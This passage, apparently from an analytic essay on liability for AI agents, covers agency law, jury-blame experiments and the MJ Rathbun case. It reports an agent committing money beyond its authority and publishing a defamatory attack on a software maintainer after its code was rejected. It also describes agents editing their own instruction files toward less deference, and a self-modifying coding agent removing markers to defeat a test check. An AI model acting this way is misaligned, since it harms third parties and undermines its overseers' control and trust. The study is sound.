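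In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. Federal employment discrimination laws cover employers' agents, and she held that Workday could be one, because Mobley alleged that employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Workday had warned that this would make every software vendor an agent. Lin replied, in effect, that a spreadsheet is different because an employer who uses one to sort applicants still makes the decision. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action open to applicants aged 40 and over across the country, but neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

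Lin treats the company, not the program, as the agent. This avoids the Restatement's objection to software as an agent, since Workday can agree to act for someone, owe duties and pay damages. If the same reasoning applied to Davos, Shortwave would be Heyneman's agent, and he could demand compensation from it for exceeding its authority. That would extend the reasoning considerably, because Lin was interpreting anti-discrimination statutes. Shortwave could also rely on its terms of service. Desai and Riedl expect companies that offer AI agents to state that they don't guarantee perfect operation, as software companies usually do.

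### Yao's three kinds of interaction

The comparisons with an employee and a contractor give opposite results for the same crashed booking system, so a court needs a reason to prefer one comparison. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) tries to base the choice on how much of the plan came from the person.

When a person uses an AI system purely as a tool, they control each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.

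In joint planning, either the person or the software may take the lead. Heyneman led by setting the goal, and left the steps to the software. The software led in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Yao would hold such professionals responsible for failing to check, but would shift some of the liability to the developer if the program had presented made-up sources as real with no sign of uncertainty.

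Autonomous drift occurs when the software replaces the person's goal with one that nobody gave it. Yao's example, based on the Garcia lawsuit, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm, although the user never asked for this.

One incident can pass through several of these stages, so a court should classify the step that did the harm. Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the agent's interaction log, and applies them to Davos. The first is whether a person set an overall goal, which Heyneman did. The second is whether the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act as a means to an end. They probably do, since the agent would have contacted people, negotiated, and accepted the sponsorship to get him into Davos. The third is whether the act was within the agent's permissions. Sending messages was, but committing money probably was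 not. The fourth is whether the act crossed a high-risk threshold, such as creating a legal obligation, without anyone confirming it, and it did.

The sponsorship was therefore an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, which makes it joint planning rather than drift. Yao applies the rule for independent contractors, so Heyneman would not automatically have to pay. Whoever built or supplied the agent might have to pay if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the loss if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to make contracts. The cryptocurrency mining would be drift, which Yao compares to a frolic, and for which he would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

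The sorting is useful, but the legal labels fit less well. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor determines who pays for damage, not who owes money under a contract. A self-employed estate agent can bind a client to a sale if the client has authorised it. So the contractor rule might settle who pays for the crashed booking system, but liability for the 24,000 francs still depends on authority. Yao also mentions authority, and it seems the sounder basis.

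The comparison with a frolic is also loose, because an employee on a frolic is doing something for himself, whereas Tasklet was only overeager. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000, in a passage Kolt quotes, that a computer will not go on a frolic "except in science fiction". Kolt thinks that such confident dismissals predate recent advances, though the evidence of self-interested behaviour in AI agents is still limited.

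Yao's most practical proposal is that agents should get confirmation before doing anything that is irreversible, affects outsiders or has legal or financial consequences. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already request approval for some technically risky actions, including running certain commands. But a text message promising 24,000 francs might never trigger that kind of safeguard, because sending a text is technically harmless. Shortwave's founder suggested a stricter rule to the New York Times, under which an agent could draft any number of emails but send none without the user's approval. That rule would have stopped the sponsorship, but it would also have meant that nothing happened overnight. Yao concedes that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

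### Developers as shadow principals

Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, uses agency law as a list of things that go wrong when people delegate, without asking courts to treat programs as legal agents. The agent knows more than the principal, has to interpret vague instructions, may not be loyal, and may pass work on to others. In Kolt's running example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online, but doesn't say which platforms it may use, which customers it may approach or what it may tell them.

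The two works differ over what to do about it. Kolt argues that the usual remedies work poorly on software. Bonuses and penalties rely on self-interest, which programs may not have. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says that giving programs self-interest would make matters worse, because a program that cared about its own money would have conflicts of interest with its user. Many failures also come from incompetence, which bonuses can't fix. Monitoring is hard when an agent works faster than its user can follow, or while the user is asleep. Kolt therefore wants new measures, including identifiers for agents, logs and access for outside auditors.

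Desai and Riedl agree that software can't consent to anything or fear a penalty, but they are less worried, because an agent that shops online has to go through the seller's software interface, which can reject an absurd order, and a card company, which checks for payment and fraud. They also accuse Kolt of recommending monitoring while declaring it impossible. That seems unfair, since Kolt claims that human monitoring is not enough by itself.

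The Davos case partly supports each side. The agent made the agreement by texting a person, who was happy to say yes, so the deal did not pass through any shop's interface. But the agent had only promised to pay, and no money had left Heyneman's account by morning, so he could still refuse and bargain.

A program can't fear a lawsuit, which is a good reason not to make it liable. This is a weaker objection to agency law as a whole, because Shortwave and Heyneman can both fear one. A more serious difficulty is that applying agency law usually requires knowing whose agent someone is. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that an AI agent's developers have a persistent but largely hidden influence over what it does, even while it supposedly acts for the user. Lee calls these developers shadow principals and thinks current agency law has no adequate way to deal with them.

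Shortwave was in that position. It could decide whether Tasklet asked before sending a message, how hard Tasklet pushed to finish a task, and what it did when instructions conflicted. Users see little of this. If Tasklet runs on another company's model, as many such products do, that company's training also influenced its behaviour. Kolt raises a related worry about loyalty, since profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents and an agent might, for instance, use a customer's confidential information to train new models.

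Agency law recognises coprincipals, who appoint the same agent together. But if a court treated Shortwave as one, Shortwave would owe the organisers for a sponsorship it had no interest in, simply because it made the software. It seems more accurate to say that Heyneman chose the task and Shortwave chose much of how it was done, and to hold each responsible for that part. Lee would adapt agency law to developers rather than abandon it. *Mobley* is one example of how a court might start, though it treats the vendor as the agent, not as another principal.

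### Whether the deployer's share shrinks as the agent chooses more

As agents become more capable, people will probably give them less detailed instructions. Someone who now tells an agent which people to contact and what to offer them may later just say "get me to Davos".

In contract, a broad instruction makes the deployer liable for more, because it gives the agent broad implied authority. A principal who grants a lot of discretion and regrets it still has to honour whatever the agent reasonably agreed to. If Heyneman had told Tasklet to do whatever it took, the organisers' claim would be much stronger.

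For damage, the contractor rule has the opposite effect, because a deployer who controls less is liable for less. Oliver thought this would create "dangerous perverse incentives", because operators could avoid liability by not controlling their programs. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also cites, similarly complains that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, so agency law stops helping just when the software behaves most unexpectedly. Ayres and Balkin reply that no one should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human.

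Yao's scheme reduces the danger by shifting to the developer any liability the deployer escapes. Switching on an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning would also count against the deployer, though the developer could not rely on one general consent for every legally important act. But to recover the cost of a crashed booking system from the developer, a software company on another continent, the organisers would have to prove that it had designed its product badly, and the case could easily cost more than the repairs. Claiming from the man who sent the agent would be much simpler.

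Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Shortwave could have added a confirmation step for all its customers at once, and is presumably better able to pay. Heyneman could have set a limit in one sentence. These are good reasons to split the final cost between them, with more going to Shortwave if its product gave him no warning that it could make financial promises. They don't justify making an injured outsider wait while the two argue, so, as with the kettle, the deployer could compensate the outsider first and then recover part of the cost from the developer.

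Under that arrangement, the deployer's share of responsibility shrinks if the agent had freedom that he did not knowingly give it and could not easily have limited, but not merely because the agent chose the means. Such freedom is harder to establish when the agent can rewrite its own instructions, because by the time of the harm it may be following rules that neither the deployer nor the developer has read.

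## Experiments on whom people blame as AI chooses more for itself

If a dispute like Heyneman's reached an American jury, the jurors would bring their own ideas about cause and blame. Psychologists have begun to test those ideas with stories that vary how many of the decisions an AI system makes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five such studies with English speakers recruited online in Britain and the United States. The first study had 50 participants and the others about 160 each.

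### The bank-hacking story

In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention banks or crime. The system considers various options, decides that hacking is the best one, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without Brown and how likely it would have been without the AI. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both completely.

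In the first study, the AI scored 80 for cause and 78 for blame, while Brown scored 42 for cause and 45 for blame. Of participants' explanations for their answers, 26% were about what Brown or the AI had intended or foreseen, 20% were about autonomy and 18% were about breaking rules.

The second study compared three versions of the story. Brown either ordered the AI to hack the bank, asked only for money as before, or gave no order at all. In the last version he merely told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign. The AI then worked out that money would increase its own influence, and decided to get some by hacking. The average ratings were:

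| Who decided what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI chose the means, participants saw it as the main cause. Letting it choose the goal as well made no statistically significant difference.

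These ratings resemble the independent-contractor rule, which favours people who leave the methods to someone else. If jurors assign blame the same way, deployers could benefit from giving vague instructions, which is the incentive Oliver worried about.

But Brown orders a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second. His ratings may therefore have fallen because he had done nothing wrong, rather than because the AI chose the means. This would also explain why the last step made no difference, since Brown is innocent and the AI breaks the law in both of the last two versions. A cleaner test would keep Brown equally innocent throughout, for example by having either him or the AI pick an investment that looks lawful and turns out to be a fraud.

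It is also strange that Brown scored 49 for blame when he had only talked about his plans. Participants' scores for him were more spread out than if they had picked numbers at random. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than any single average.

### The same crime by a person

The third study swapped the roles: the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, he scored 94 for blame. The AI had scored 74 for making the same choice in the second study. When the AI ordered the hack, Brown scored 87 and the AI 57.

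When the human and the AI had both knowingly taken part in the crime, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as a kind of mechanism, whereas a person could have refused. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought the AI had.

Other experiments have not found such a clear preference for blaming humans. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people generally blamed AI systems, humans and companies about equally, except that an AI got less blame when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and no harm resulted. They favour the explanation that people are trying to avoid a responsibility gap, presumably by looking for someone other than the machine to blame once harm has occurred.

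### Adding the developer

Brown and the AI were the only suspects in the first three studies. The fourth added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated the developer 78 for both cause and blame, Brown 86 and 88, and the AI 54 and 49. They thought the developer had been better able than Brown to foresee the loss, even though Brown had ordered the hack.

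In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked. The developer scored 82 for both cause and blame, the AI 73 and 68, and Brown 38 and 36. Brown had scored 51 and 50 in the second study, which had no developer in the story. The AI's ratings were only about 6 and 5 points lower than in that study, and the drop was not significant.

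Carro and Lagnado conclude that naming the developer reduces what people attribute to the user, Brown, but not what they attribute to the AI. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Brown's ratings did not fall significantly more than the AI's. They also compared separate groups of participants, whose average ages were 38 and 46. When Brown had ordered the hack, adding the developer did not significantly change his ratings for cause or blame. On the other hand, his ratings fell in the shopping version even though leaving the AI unsupervised made him look more careless.

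The evidence is clearer that participants judged the developer harshly. They judged a developer that ignored a known danger about as harshly as one that had not tested enough to find it, although courts usually treat the first as worse. A plaintiff who can show only that a company failed to test its model may therefore get more sympathy from jurors than the law suggests. But the developer was at fault in both stories, so the results don't show how people would judge one that had tested carefully.

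The last study left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the AI chose to hack, the tool scored 78 for cause and the model 69. Brown scored 25, about half his score when the AI was described as a single system, and his blame fell from 50 to 28, although he did the same thing in both stories. The comparison is again between different groups, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to that alone. It suggests that a deployer's lawyer might help their client just by telling the jury how many components the agent has.

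Carro and Lagnado think their results are evidence against a responsibility gap because people still held humans responsible when the AI acted autonomously. The criminal law scholar Monika Simmler similarly found no discernible gap in people's answers, although intelligent technology shifted whom they held to account. These findings don't refute Matthias, because he argued that holding anyone responsible would be unjust, which could be true even if people still do it.

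### What makes people blame a machine

People may blame a machine because it broke a norm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, tested this in three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third study, blaming one also reduced the blame participants gave the other.

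This supports the simpler explanation of the bank results, that Brown's ratings fell because only the AI had broken the law. It doesn't explain why a human hacker scored 94 and an AI hacker 74. The difference may be that the humans and machines in Meier and colleagues' stories acted independently, whereas Brown and the AI gave each other instructions.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reached a rather different conclusion, based on three studies with 1,153 participants. The studies used stories about AI systems that made harmful decisions about people. Participants blamed designers more if a decision seemed unfair, and users more if it seemed harmful, but neither made much difference to how much they blamed the AI. That depended on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all. Participants who thought it did blamed the AI as much as the people involved,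 while the others did not blame it.

If jurors are divided in this way, the average rating for an AI system describes hardly anyone, and the outcome of a trial might depend on which kind of juror the lawyers select. Lima and colleagues also wanted to find out whether people blame AI systems more when the systems seem more autonomous, but their attempt to vary how autonomous the systems seemed did not work. They found that simple explanations from the AI for its decisions had no effect on blame. An explanation that revealed discrimination, by race or gender for example, increased the blame on developers and users but not on the AI.

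Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested whether people blame a company less when its robot is more capable. They gave 347 Americans a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite knowing that there is a 20% chance it will pollute the groundwater. In one version, Jarvis has no concept of pollution or human health. In another, it has both concepts and can reason about what people think and feel. Participants blamed the more capable robot more. They also judged that the company had acted less wrongly in using it, but the drop in the company's blame narrowly missed statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart nevertheless conclude that blame shifts from the user to the machine, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

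### Programmed or learned

None of these stories explains where the machine's choice came from. Participants read only that the system that hacked Zonda National Bank had decided "autonomously". It could have been following a rule someone wrote, a pattern it had learned in training, or a line it had added to its own instruction file.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a marketing study, *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), which reports eight experiments on how people react to a company after an employee or an algorithm makes a mistake. In one, an electronics retailer raised money to fight Covid-19 under a headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus", and later apologised. Participants could give the charity some of the 150 cents they earned in the study. They gave an average of 21 cents after reading that an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents after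 reading that managers had.

However, people were less forgiving when the algorithm that made the mistake used machine learning. Srinivasan and Abi had predicted this, reasoning that an algorithm that learns seems more like a mind, so people hold it more responsible and also think worse of the company. If they are right, a company can't count on such an algorithm to draw blame away from it.

But disliking a brand is different from finding a company legally at fault. The prediction also relies on a definition of machine learning as software that can modify itself without human help, which does not distinguish learned from self-modified behaviour. A direct test could have everyone read about the same refusal in the faulty kettle case, but give each group a different explanation. One group would learn that a programmer had put two rows in the wrong order, another that the model had learned from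 old conversations, and a third that the agent had written the rule itself overnight. Each group would then divide the cost between the shop and the developer.

### When jurors can't blame the AI

A jury has to divide the cost, and ratings on separate scales can't show how it would do that. The jury in the Tesla case had to divide the fault between McGee and Tesla, and could not give any of it to Autopilot. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to the AI's share in such cases. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

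At first, 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of the two cases they judged. In one case, an AI system leaked an author's unpublished manuscript after her editor had used the system. Three participants initially divided the fault the same way, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When they had to leave out the AI, the first moved its 15% to the company. The second spread it roughly in proportion to the other shares, which raised the author's share to 12%. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

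If the author had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she would get $90,000 under the first juror's judgment, $88,000 under the second's and $75,000 under the third's. She did the same thing in each case, and all three jurors had originally agreed about her.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure is the relevant one if a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. But many of these participants had only scaled up the remaining shares proportionally, as American law commonly does when one of several wrongdoers can't pay. In 27% of the answers, the victim or the user still got a larger share than proportional scaling would have given them. Some of that may be chance, because people often change their answers when asked the same question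 twice, and Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the original question again.

This matters even in California, where a defendant may not argue that its AI caused the harm autonomously, because jurors can think so without hearing it from a lawyer. One participant gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data "without checking with anyone first", and wouldn't separately blame the company that deployed it. A juror who thinks this way has to assign that 65% elsewhere, and may assign part of it to the victim.

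A real trial could change these judgments in either direction. The participants read a paragraph or so and decided alone, whereas jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers dispute the facts, and must persuade one another. In a real version of the bank case, the developer and the user would probably disagree about whether the AI had chosen the means, and the user's exact words would be evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect full compensation from either. This would help if jurors moved the AI's share of the blame to a user who couldn't pay, since the company would have to cover it. It would not help a victim whose own share had gone up. In about a quarter of the answers that had blamed the AI, only the victim took on any of the AI's share.

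## Self-modified conduct: the agent that attacked a software maintainer

The blame experiments left out the origin of a machine's choice, which became the main question after an AI agent published an attack on a software developer in February 2026. People tried to find out whether the agent's deployer had written the instructions behind the attack or the agent had added them itself, but the surviving evidence isn't enough to tell.

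### The rejected code

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the program with the self-editable SOUL.md file. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects, it proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Matplotlib gets 130 million downloads a month, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, saw that the proposal came from an AI agent's account and closed it.

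In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and it had taken him longer to describe it for them than it would have taken to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

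The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a 1,100-word post about him on its own blog, which it then linked to under the closed proposal. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the comment containing the link, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping behavior" and added "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent's post included invented facts, and Shambaugh considers it defamatory, but no court has ruled on it. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

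About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility within days. No one took responsibility for the agent's post until its deployer came forward anonymously six days after the attack.

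### The deployer's account

The deployer described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They gave it an isolated virtual machine and its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so no single company could see everything it did. Its job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. They also told it to set its own reminders and to blog frequently about its work, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

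Shambaugh published long extracts from this account. The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials before and after it suggest that a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the deployer told it only that "you should act more professional". Their apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". They did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six days.

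### How the file worked

The deployer also published the agent's SOUL.md. It had "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" in place of OpenClaw's default "You're becoming someone", and "Have strong opinions" in place of "Have opinions". It also contained instructions not to stand down, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and to champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file still ended with the default line inviting the agent to update it.

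As with the refund assistant, a file like this can change behaviour without changing the model's weights, because the software includes the file in the text the model responds to. If the file contains "Don't stand down", an indignant reply to a rejection becomes more likely. An edit also affects later sessions, including any in which the agent edits the file again.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) ran a small experiment to test whether restoring an agent's earlier self-description also restores its behaviour. An OpenAI model answered five difficult work questions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, and a second model scored how terse and decisive the answers were. The average score was 2.0 with a self-description that stressed caution and 7.0 with one that stressed quick decisions. The agent then built up memories while using the second description. When Tallam restored the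 cautious description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained.

The lasting effect may have come from the agent's memories rather than the edited description. Users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence while the agent was building up those memories, which might have made any agent hastier. Tallam did not test an agent that had met the same users with the cautious description in place. Either way, a deployer who deletes a bad line can't assume the agent will go back to its old behaviour.

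*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) reports that most edits to such files are harmless, which makes the rare harmful one hard to spot. *MicroVerse* (2026) simulates agents that rewrite their own profiles, and warns that a changed self-description does not prove changed actions. So even proof that Rathbun itself had written "Don't stand down" would not establish that the line caused the attack.

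### Shambaugh's estimates

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered it or saw and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

He bases this partly on GitHub data showing that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. The agent's long posts came too close together for a person to have researched and written them. They also read like AI prose, whereas the deployer's own post rambles and has spelling mistakes.

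All this is good evidence against a human impostor, but only weak evidence about whether the deployer ordered the attack. They could have typed "write a post about him" in a few seconds, and the agent would have done the rest at the same speed and in the same style. The evidence that the agent acted alone is mostly the deployer's denial, the agent's comments that it received guidance only afterwards, its apology, and a file that seems to explain the attack. Nearly all of this came from the deployer or from accounts they controlled. The deployer also stayed anonymous, and the hype around OpenClaw gave them a reason to pretend the agent acted alone. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, but they depend heavily on whether the deployer is telling the truth.

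He thinks the exact answer matters little, because easy and untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is true of the danger to future victims, but we need to know who did what to decide who should be held responsible for this attack.

If the deployer ordered the attack, they are to blame much as if they had written it themselves, and the contents of SOUL.md hardly matter. The makers of OpenClaw could not have known about the order. The model's developer might have prevented the attack by training the model to refuse. If a person only pretended to be an agent, the makers of OpenClaw had no part in the attack, and a model developer was involved only if that person used a chatbot to write the post.

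### If the deployer wrote the file

The 75% covers a range of possibilities. At one end, the deployer wrote SOUL.md more or less as published. Shambaugh thinks some lines sound distinctly human, including the "God" line and one that misspells "amendment".

In that case the deployer knew what the file contained, even if they never imagined an attack on a particular volunteer. A commentator Shambaugh quotes called it "a very tame configuration", and the rule against being an asshole arguably prohibited the attack. But the deployer had also told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to answer comments without asking, so the agent was likely to write publicly about someone who had turned down its code, and no one would check the post first. A hostile post was therefore a foreseeable kind of harm, and the deployer could have prevented it by requiring approval for any post that named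 a person. They could not easily dismiss the attack as a frolic, since it was apparently meant to get the code accepted.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and stores all its data there, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), so its makers could not have foreseen this particular incident. But they could have expected some owners to write aggressive files, and could have programmed the software to hold public posts for approval unless the owner turned that off.

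The defaults provide for something similar only through written instructions. In November 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* included the instruction "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for". An undated version has "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Rathbun's file contained neither line, though it isn't clear whether the default in February included one that could have been removed. A model can ignore these instructions, and an owner or an agent can delete them.

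The companies behind the models could see less than the deployer, but they could test their models. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write this sort of attack when someone asks through their websites. A developer could check whether its model still refuses after days of unsupervised work with a combative instruction file. This test would not have predicted a post about Shambaugh, but it might have revealed a tendency to write such attacks.

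### If the agent rewrote it

At the other end of the range, the agent gradually changed the file through its own edits. The deployer said they could not tell which model had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech. In a passage that a Hacker News commenter quoted, they said they had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and wrote "I assume that is where some configuration drift occurred".

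Something similar may have happened to another agent, Hazel_OC. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes how it edited its SOUL.md file over 30 days. The changes consistently gave it more autonomy and made it less deferential, and its owner didn't know about most of them until the agent compared the versions. One case doesn't show how common such drift is.

The lines that sound like AI prose, which Shambaugh treats as evidence of self-editing, are weaker evidence than they appear. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* contains a prompt that owners can use to have an agent rewrite its file, and several of Rathbun's lines, including those on brevity and swearing, match it almost word for word. The guide is undated, so it may not be the source, but these lines probably came from some shared text rather than the agent's experience. "Don't stand down", the free speech line, the "God" line and "Everything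 else is fair game" have no match in the guide, and they seem the most likely to have contributed to the attack.

The prompt also tells the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate. If the deployer used it, they may have started an edit that removed a rule about asking first, without having that rule in mind. It would then be hard to attribute the file clearly to either the deployer or the agent. Shambaugh thinks the deployer probably wrote a few lines and the agent added some of its own.

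If the agent wrote the crucial lines, the deployer knew less than if they had written them, but had almost as much control. They had left in the invitation for the agent to edit the file, which was short enough to read in a couple of minutes. They had also spread the work across several companies' models, so no one else could watch the whole agent, which gave the deployer more reason to check it.

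The makers of OpenClaw bear more responsibility in this version, because they designed the file to change. The default file includes an instruction to tell the user about any edit, but the agent can change or ignore that instruction. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the file with the previous day's copy and sent the owner the differences, whatever the model did.

The rotation makes it hard even to tell which developer's model was involved. One company's model could have written "Don't stand down" and another's could have acted on it weeks later. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect of changing models. Researchers run the same files on one model several times to see how much its behaviour normally varies, then switch models and check whether the difference is larger. Applying this test to Rathbun's file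 could show which models are prone to such attacks, but not which one wrote this attack.

The deployer's position became much harder to defend once the agent reported the reaction to its post, regardless of who wrote the file. The deployer could have deleted the post and stopped the agent that day. The Singapore judges' point about people who knowingly leave a program running applies here, even though the deployer may not have been after money.

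### The missing records

A history of changes to SOUL.md could show when each line appeared, and the session transcripts could show whether the deployer or the agent wrote it. The transcripts should also contain any order to attack Shambaugh. A record of which model was running at the time would identify the developer.

Much of this may once have existed. According to the *agent workspace* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software keeps session transcripts on the owner's machine. If the version-control program git is installed, OpenClaw also sets it up for a new agent's files, but git preserves an old version only if someone, or the agent, saves it.

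Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history before the deployer came forward, but he only ever got one version. The agent also posted a copy, but it lacked the last several lines, which in the deployer's copy include the invitation to edit. The agent's comments are no more reliable, since it wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

Shambaugh then asked the deployer to shut the agent down. According to the agent's GitHub profile, as quoted by Slashdot, the deployer deleted its virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The agent could have been stopped without deleting them. GitHub's activity data survives, but it shows only when the account acted, not what the deployer typed.

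Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the incident to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They checked OpenClaw against 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found that 17 applied. For example, its licence disclaims liability, it has no central off switch, and no one could reconstruct why the agent wrote the attack.

The paper argues that accountability is unachievable until the arrangement changes, but here a fairly small change might have been enough. It acknowledges that the deployer "could have prevented the behavior", so someone was responsible, and the main difficulty was finding that person. If GitHub had required a verified owner for each agent's account, Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to on the first day.

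### Tay and the research systems

Microsoft had a similar embarrassment in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot it expected to learn from conversations. Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst messages only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so it isn't clear how much the bot had learned. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. As both developer and deployer, Microsoft could see what Tay was posting, switch it off and apologise under its own name, whereas the only person who could switch Rathbun off was anonymous.

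Researchers have since built systems that modify themselves much more thoroughly, usually under tighter limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, including its tools and the steps it follows, while the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. In each round, the software picks an earlier version of the agent, has it change its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers chose the tests and the method for picking versions, and ran everything in an isolated environment. Even so, one version got around a check for invented test results by removing the markers the check relied on. The researchers could trace this because they kept a record of every change.

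SEAL, which researchers at MIT also published in 2025, changes the weights. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. The researchers then reward the notes that help it answer questions about the passage without seeing it again. It answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, but repeated updates made it forget earlier material. The researchers set the limits by choosing the passages, the questions and the reward. They could read the notes, but not the resulting change in the weights. As Tallam puts it, a change to the weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction", so if an agent like this attacked someone, its instruction file might contain nothing harmful.

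The agents in *MicroVerse* are more like Rathbun, because they change a written description of themselves. They can revise their current profile but not their original one, and only when the researchers allow it. In a pilot, 27 of the 111 moral boundaries that agents added for themselves were about self-deception. The software records the profiles at fixed intervals, even if nothing has changed. A similar record of Rathbun's file would have shown roughly when "Don't stand down" first appeared and how long the deployer had to notice it before the attack.

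## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

MJ Rathbun's deployer let the agent edit its instruction file and never said which edits were acceptable. By contrast, a company applying to sell an AI medical device in the United States can list the changes it expects to make later, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve them together with the device. The list and its supporting documents are called a predetermined change control plan.

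The FDA's usual procedure doesn't suit software that improves with new data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A company that wants to make a significant change later generally has to apply again. In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, which let it approve future changes in advance, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version.

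### What a plan contains

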